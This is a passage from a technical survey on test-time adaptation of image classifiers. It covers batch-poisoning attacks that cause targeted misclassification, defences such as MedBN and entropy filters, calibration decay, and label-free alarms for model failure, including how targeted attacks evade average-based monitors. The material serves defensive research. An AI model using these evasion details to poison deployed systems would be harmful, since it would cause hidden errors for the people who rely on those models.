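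With Tent on a ResNet-50 and an attacker controlling half of each batch, the attack succeeded on 92% to 97% of marked ImageNet-C images, depending on the mark. Without the attack, the marks had almost no effect. When the attacker's share of the batch varied and was usually near 10%, average success fell to about 38%.

The attack hardly changed the overall mix of predictions. On CIFAR-10-C, the KL divergence between the predicted class frequencies with and without the attack was 0.006, compared with more than 0.03 for an earlier attack. But Nguyen and Nguyen did not report accuracy on unmarked images. Similar class frequencies do not prove similar accuracy, because a model can make more errors without changing how often it predicts each class.

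Average accuracy would barely reveal such an attack, even if it were known exactly. If 20 of 10,000 road-sign images carry the mark and the model misreads all 20, average accuracy falls by at most 0.2 percentage points. Average entropy is no better as a warning, because the attacker's images had lower entropy than ordinary ones and could make adaptation look successful. Anyone monitoring a model therefore has to check individual predictions where an error would be harmful, as well as averages.

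Comparing the model's predictions for an image and an altered copy might still reveal the attack. Nguyen and Nguyen measured how often these predictions differed, and how far this rate was from the rate under normal adaptation. The difference was 21.1 on CIFAR-10-C, where zero means no change.

The attack's effect has been traced to shared batch-norm statistics, so it would not work in the same form on a layer-norm transformer. An attacker would have to produce equally selective errors through weight updates, which is probably harder because those updates affect all later images.

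### Using the median in batch norm

In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) replace the batch mean with the median, which is less sensitive to extreme values. For the values 1, 2, 3 and 52, the median is 2.5 and the mean is 14.5. They prove that the median stays within the range of the ordinary values if fewer than half of all values are malicious, whereas a single malicious value can move the mean by any amount.

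MedBN still averages the squared distances from the median to get the variance, so an extreme value can affect the scale. In the example, the standardized value of 3 stays positive but shrinks from 1.22 to 0.06. Replacing this average with a median as well gave a stronger defence but reduced accuracy too much.

Park and colleagues tested MedBN against an attacker with full knowledge of the model, the batch and the defence. On a ResNet-50 with Tent, 20 malicious images in a batch of 200 caused the attacker's chosen error in 91.47% of attempts with ordinary batch norm and 0.44% with MedBN. Without an attack, MedBN raised the error rate on ImageNet-C from 66.6% to 69.6% when the model only recomputed its batch statistics.

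Nguyen and Nguyen found MedBN much less effective. On CIFAR-10-C with Tent, it reduced their attack's success rate only from 89.6% to 78.0%. This does not contradict the theory, because their attacker supplied exactly half of each batch and the proof covers only attackers who supply less than half. But it shows that the defence can fail when one user dominates a batch.

Wu and colleagues proposed combining the batch statistics with those stored from training. When Park and colleagues tested a version of this on ImageNet-C, it reduced the success rate of targeted attacks from 97.8% to 32.2% for a model that updated only its statistics. Neither defence applies to a transformer that uses layer normalisation.

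### Defences that carry over to transformers

Entropy filters work with any architecture, but they should isolate a rejected image more completely in a layer-norm transformer, where it has no effect on other images. In a batch-norm network, the image has already affected the batch mean and variance by the time the filter rejects it.

Malicious images can pass the filter because they can produce confident predictions. Park and colleagues made 20% of each batch malicious and found that at least 15% of the images that passed the filter were malicious. These malicious images also had small gradients, so SAR's search for flat regions did not address them, since it is meant to limit large gradients.

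Su and colleagues added several defences to entropy minimization on CIFAR-10-C, again with half of the stream malicious. One attack used images with uncertain predictions, and the other used images with confident but wrong predictions. The entropy limit was 0.05 ln K, which for ten classes admits only predictions with a top probability above about 97%.

| Defences | Error, confident attack | Error, uncertain attack |
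|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Entropy limit | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| Entropy limit and consistency across altered copies | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| The same, with slow weight averaging | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| Random restoration of weights only | 29.7% | 50.7% |

Combining all three defences (fourth row) brings the error close to 19.7%, which is Tent's error without an attack. None of the defences depends on batch norm, so all three could protect a transformer, though how much they would help is unknown.

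An attacker can also adapt to a defence. Nguyen and Nguyen found that CoTTA, which averages weights slowly, reduced their attack's success rate to about 13%. When they altered the malicious images to get around this defence, the rate rose to 41%.

Defences that clean or compress the input have had mixed results. Cong and colleagues found that JPEG compression, random resizing and fewer colour levels did not stop their attack on test-time training. Training the model on malicious images in advance did stop it, but lowered the model's general accuracy and made each pass through the training data about 13 times slower. Someone who has only a finished checkpoint also cannot use this defence.

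Resets limit how long the damage lasts but not how severe it becomes. RDumb's schedule, for example, could leave a damaged model in use for almost 64,000 images. Su and colleagues tested random restoration, a partial reset that restores about 1% of the weights at each step. It helped on its own but gave no extra benefit when combined with the other three defences.

An operator could address the cause more directly by keeping a separate set of layer-norm parameters for each user, so that malicious images would affect only the account that sent them. This would take little extra storage, but adaptation would be slower because each copy would learn from one user's images alone. The separation is incomplete in federated personalization, where devices adapt locally and share what they learn. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) presents a poisoning attack on this setting.

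## Detecting that an adapted model has failed

An operator without labels cannot measure a model's accuracy and often relies on its confidence instead. For a frozen model, a drop in confidence is a useful sign that fog or noise is causing errors. Entropy minimization makes this sign less reliable because it raises confidence whether or not the predictions improve. Entropy can fall because the model has adapted to the fog or because it has started to assign every image to the same class.

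In *AETTA*, Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024) measured how misleading confidence can become. They used Tent to adapt a ResNet-18 to the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100-C in sequence. As accuracy fell, confidence rose and the predictions concentrated on a few classes. Estimating accuracy from average confidence gave a mean error of 58 percentage points. With SAR, which did not fail in this test, the mean error was still 24 points.

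### Calibration after entropy minimization

*Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) reports calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, for a ViT-Base on ImageNet-C at severity 5:

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error, points |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 39.8% | 7.5 |
| Tent | 53.9% | 8.8 |
| SAR | 58.2% | 9.3 |
| EATA | 62.6% | 14.6 |
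| CoTTA | 50.5% | 27.6 |
| MEMO | 45.6% | 35.6 |
| EATA-C | 66.7% | 5.1 |

EATA raised accuracy by almost 23 points but nearly doubled the calibration error, so adaptation can make a model more accurate while making its confidence a worse guide to when it is wrong. Tent's figure looks better than it should because Tent was reset for each corruption, while EATA, SAR and CoTTA kept their adapted weights from one corruption to the next. Even so, Tent raised the calibration error on Gaussian noise from 14.2 to 24.1 points.

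In the same tests on a ResNet-50 with batch norm, Tent's entropy step made calibration worse. Recomputing the batch statistics alone cut the calibration error from 12.6 to 2.7 points, and adding the entropy step raised it to 8.5. A transformer with layer norm has no batch statistics to recompute, so it gets only the entropy step.

EATA-C, the one method in the table that improved calibration, mostly replaces the entropy loss with one that trains a copy of the network, with some layers skipped at random, to agree with the full network. When the two predict different classes, EATA-C raises entropy instead of lowering it.

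Calibration also worsens as adaptation continues. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Tent's calibration error on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise tripled between the start and the end of the stream. Temperature scaling, the standard correction, fails here because it divides the logits by a constant chosen to suit the model before adaptation.

The same paper proposes SICL, which ignores the model's stated confidence. It alters the style of an image's early features 20 times and counts how often the prediction stays the same. A collapsed model would pass this test perfectly, so SICL also distorts the features that carry the content:

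confidence = (share unchanged by style) × (1 − share unchanged by content)

SICL calculates confidence by multiplying the share of style changes that leave a prediction the same by the share of content changes that alter it. If a prediction stays the same under 18 of 20 style changes and 2 of 20 content changes, its confidence is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A model that always answers "geyser" gets 1 × 0 = 0, because changing the content never changes its answer. On a ViT-Base adapted with Tent to ImageNet-C, SICL had a calibration error of 15.5 points, compared with 19.8 for temperature scaling. This gap is weak evidence that SICL is better calibrated, because several of the SICL paper's transformer results are identical across different datasets or streams, possibly through copying errors.

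### A statistical alarm

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, designed an alarm that doesn't need confidence to be calibrated. Confidence only has to separate right answers from wrong ones reasonably well. The method needs some labelled clean images, 1,000 in most of the experiments, but no labels from the stream:

1. The frozen model classifies the clean images. Its error rate, plus an allowance for the limited sample, gives an upper bound U on its true error.
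2. Each prediction gets an uncertainty score, u = 1 − p_top. The monitor picks the threshold that best separates errors from correct answers on the clean images, as measured by the F1 score. Predictions above the threshold are "flagged".
3. After every update, the adapted model classifies the same clean images again and the monitor picks a new threshold. With a fixed threshold, Tent would push more and more predictions below it just by raising confidence.
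4. The monitor counts how many of the new images the adapted model flags and computes a lower bound L on the average error since the stream began.
5. If L exceeds U plus a tolerance, the alarm goes off.

The lower bound in step 4 starts from an identity. The error rate equals the share of flagged images, minus those flagged but correct, plus the errors that escaped flagging. Without labels, only the first of these is visible. Schirmer and colleagues therefore subtract C_0, the share of clean images that the frozen model flagged but classified correctly. With F_k as the flagged share of batch k,

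average error after t batches ≥ (1/t) Σ_k F_k − C_0

Suppose the frozen model gets 15% of the 1,000 clean images wrong and flags another 5% that it gets right. The sampling allowance is about 6 points, so U is 21%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm line is 26%.

When fog appears, the adapted models flag 40% of the images on average, so the bound is 40 − 5 = 35%. Suppose the uncertainty in C_0 lowers this by another 5 points, to 30%. Because the number of foggy images is limited, the monitor also subtracts an allowance that shrinks as more arrive. When the allowance is 10 points, L is 20% and the alarm does not go off. Once the allowance drops below 4 points, L exceeds 26% and the alarm goes off.

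### The guarantee and its assumption

If the average error never exceeds the frozen model's clean error by more than the tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most α_source + α_test. Schirmer and colleagues set these to 0.025 and 0.175, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 20%, however long the stream runs. The guarantee does not cover missed failures. It also assumes that images are independent, but consecutive camera frames are not.

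The label-free version rests on a further assumption:

(flagged but correct, stream) ≤ (flagged but correct, clean) + (errors not flagged, stream)

In the example, suppose 4% of the foggy images are false alarms (flagged but classified correctly) and 6% are misclassified but not flagged. The assumption holds because 4 ≤ 5 + 6, and the true error is 40 − 4 + 6 = 42%, above the bound of 35%. The assumption fails if the model's confidence drops on many images that it still classifies correctly, and false alarms could then exceed 20%. Checking the assumption requires labels for the stream, which the operator does not have.

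Schirmer and colleagues had those labels and found that the assumption usually held for adapted models. It failed slightly at the start for a convolutional network on satellite images. It failed throughout for a frozen ViT-Base on severe Gaussian noise, because a frozen model's threshold is never updated.

### How the alarm performed

The transformer tests used a ViT-Base and Gaussian noise. The alarm did not go off on clean ImageNet images. At severity 5, it went off within 25 batches of 32 images for Tent, SAR, CoTTA and SHOT, another adaptation method. When the noise grew gradually, the label-free bound closely followed one computed with labels. A simpler monitor that treated uncertainty as the error rate missed the violation in three of four such tests and raised a false alarm on clean images with CoTTA.

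Schirmer and colleagues also forced a collapse by running Tent with a learning rate of 0.1 on mild noise. The model soon gave every image the same class, and the alarm went off shortly after. The labelled clean images probably explain why it went off even though a collapsed model is almost certain of everything. A collapsed model gets nearly all of those images wrong too, so the best threshold flags nearly everything.

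The same reasoning suggests that this check could miss some failures. A model could stay accurate on clean photographs while confidently misclassifying dogs in foggy images. The clean photographs would give no reason to lower the threshold, and many of the errors would go undetected.

The uncertainty-based alarm failed for T3A and STAD, which adapt only the final classification layer. Both methods rescale that layer, which made the uncertainty scores too similar to separate errors from correct answers. Measuring the distance from an image's features to the nearest class prototype worked better, so the score has to suit the adaptation method.

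Delay is a more general problem because the monitor averages over the entire stream. Suppose a model misclassifies 15% of images for 1,000 batches and then misclassifies all of them. The average error takes another 149 batches, or about 4,800 images, to reach 26%, and even a monitor with access to every label could not raise an alarm sooner. A shorter window would react faster but would need a different guarantee.

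The monitor as designed also needs a lot of computation, because the model classifies 1,000 clean images for every batch of 32 new ones. With 100 clean images, it detected failure only slightly later in the gradual test and about as quickly in the others.

### Estimating accuracy from predictions that change

An alarm does not tell an operator how accurate the model is. Press and colleagues estimate this with weighted flips, which count how many predictions change during adaptation:

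1. Before adapting, record the predicted class and the confidence for 1,000 images from the stream.
2. Adapt the model for 1,000 updates with RDumb.
3. Classify the same 1,000 images again. Each changed prediction, or flip, adds its initial confidence percentile c_i, so flips of confident predictions count most.
4. Convert the total into an accuracy with a curve fitted on labelled images.

For a ResNet-50, with W as the sum of c_i over the flipped images, the curve is

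estimated accuracy = 0.00036 W² − 0.32 W + 75.66

If 200 predictions flip and their average percentile is 0.4, W is 80 and the estimate is 52%. The idea follows from the clustering account of entropy minimization. Images that already form tight clusters change little during adaptation, and the model tends to be accurate on them.

Over 23 datasets, the weighted-flip estimate had a mean absolute error of 5.75 points for a ResNet-50. The next best method, COT, which compares the model's outputs on new and clean images, had an error of 8.17 points. But COT was more accurate on all four collections of corrupted images, including ImageNet-C.

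The ranking for corruption reverses on a ViT-B/16. The table gives the mean absolute error in points. "Original curve" means the curve fitted on the ResNet-50.

| Images | ResNet-50, flips | ResNet-50, COT | ViT-B/16, flips, original curve | ViT-B/16, flips, new curve | ViT-B/16, COT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 4.8 | 2.2 | 8.3 | 1.6 | 22.2 |
| Quick drawings | 2.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 13.0 | 0.3 |
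| Average of ten datasets | 4.1 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 16.4 |

Fitting a curve on the transformer itself makes the estimate very good for corrupted images, but it requires labelled images with several kinds of noise, and it made the estimate for drawings much worse. On the ResNet-50, the largest errors were 21.6 points on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A and 18.1 points on images from unknown classes. The method works poorly on CIFAR-10-C, where at most about five predictions flipped per dataset.

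The main limitation of weighted flips for detecting failure is that they estimate the accuracy of the pretrained model. A high count means that the images were hard for that model, but it does not show whether adaptation then corrected the predictions or ruined them. The estimate also takes many updates to become accurate. On the ResNet-50, the average error over the ten datasets was 10.1 points after 50 updates and 3.0 after 500, which was lower than after 1,000.

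Lee and colleagues estimate the accuracy of the current, adapted model. They classify each batch again ten times with dropout, which randomly omits parts of the network's intermediate outputs, and measure how often the answer changes. Because a collapsed model hardly ever changes its answer, they enlarge the estimate when the predictions favour few classes:

estimated error = D × (E / log K)^(−3)

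D is the rate of disagreement and E is the entropy of the batch's average prediction. If D is 20%, the estimated error is 20% when E is at its maximum, meaning the average prediction is uniform, and 39% when E is at 80% of its maximum. In the CIFAR-100-C test where average confidence was wrong by 58 points, this estimate was wrong by 6.

The correction has the same problem with small batches as information maximization. With 64 images and 1,000 classes, confident predictions keep E below about 60% of its maximum. The correction would then turn a disagreement of 5% into an estimated error of 23%, even if the model were working well. Lee and colleagues tested a ResNet-18, whose predictions on ImageNet-C are rarely that confident, so a stronger transformer might be more affected.

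### What each signal can and cannot catch

| Signal | Catches | Misses | False alarms from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormally low entropy | complete prediction collapse | errors spread over many classes | clear images that deserve confidence |
| Predicted class frequencies | growing bias toward a few classes | errors that leave the frequencies unchanged | streams that really are imbalanced |
| Weighted flips | images that are hard for the pretrained model | whether adaptation helped or hurt | adaptation that corrects many predictions |
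| Dropout disagreement with correction | unstable predictions and collapse | stable errors spread over many classes | imbalanced streams, small batches |
| Statistical bound | average error well above the clean level | recent failures after a long good period | correct but unusually hesitant predictions |

Low entropy is the weakest of these signals in practice. Lee and colleagues compared reset rules on six adaptation methods, and SAR's entropy rule made no difference for four of them. One of the four was EATA, which was failing badly; resets based on the dropout estimate raised its accuracy by 48.6 points.

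The frequencies of predicted classes give earlier warning, as does feature inequity, which Niu and colleagues saw grow before a collapse. On an imbalanced stream, however, a long run of one class, such as buses, can skew the class frequencies and look like a collapse. Hwang and colleagues' reset rule partly avoids this problem by counting predictions on stored images, one per class.

Another easy check is to measure the adapted model's accuracy on labelled clean images. In tests by Lee and colleagues, this gave a good estimate of a failing model's accuracy on corrupted images, with an error of only 1.7 points for EATA on CIFAR-100-C. For SAR, which was working, it overestimated accuracy on the corrupted images by about 38 points. The check can therefore reveal that a model has failed, but it cannot measure how well a working model handles corruptions such as fog.

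All these signals summarize many images, so a targeted attack on a few of them would probably go unnoticed.

### Responding to an alarm

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) treats raising an alarm and responding to it as separate problems, and adaptation as one possible response. If the model is already adapting, an operator can reset it and let it continue adapting, switch back to the frozen model, or take it out of service and retrain it.

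The alarm of Schirmer and colleagues does not help an operator choose between these. It compares the adapted model's error with the frozen model's error on clean images, but whether adaptation does net harm depends on the frozen model's error on the corrupted images. Severe noise can therefore set off the alarm even when adaptation is helping. In the calibration tests above, switching from Tent to the frozen ViT-Base would have lowered accuracy by 14 points.

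A few labels from the stream can show whether the adapted model has become less accurate than the frozen one. The operator runs both models on the same images and labels only those on which they disagree, because images on which they agree don't affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose the models disagree on 30 of 100 images, and the frozen model is right on 17 of these, the adapted model on 8 and neither on 5. The frozen model's accuracy on this sample is then 9 percentage points higher, which is a reason to stop using the adapted model.

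A reset suits a model that adapted well at first and then deteriorated. Lee and colleagues reset their models when the estimated accuracy fell below 20% or kept declining. This added 11.7 points on average across the six methods, compared with 8.7 from resetting every time the corruption actually changed. But SAR, RoTTA and SoTTA lost between 5 and 6 points each, because the resets discarded adaptation that was mostly working.

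Resetting doesn't help if the model fails again straight away. Lim and colleagues ran ROID on ViT-Tiny, a much smaller transformer, at the hardest level of CCC. Accuracy was at chance level, 0.10%, whether they used no resets, scheduled resets or their own triggered resets. The operator then has to stop adapting or change the method.

Returning to the frozen model ends the damage from updates, but the label-free monitor is less reliable afterwards, because its assumption failed for a frozen ViT-Base under severe noise. If the frozen model is also too inaccurate, the remaining option is to retrain it on labelled images from the new conditions. Restarting the monitor after any of these changes removes the old errors from its average, but each restart has its own 20% chance of a false alarm.
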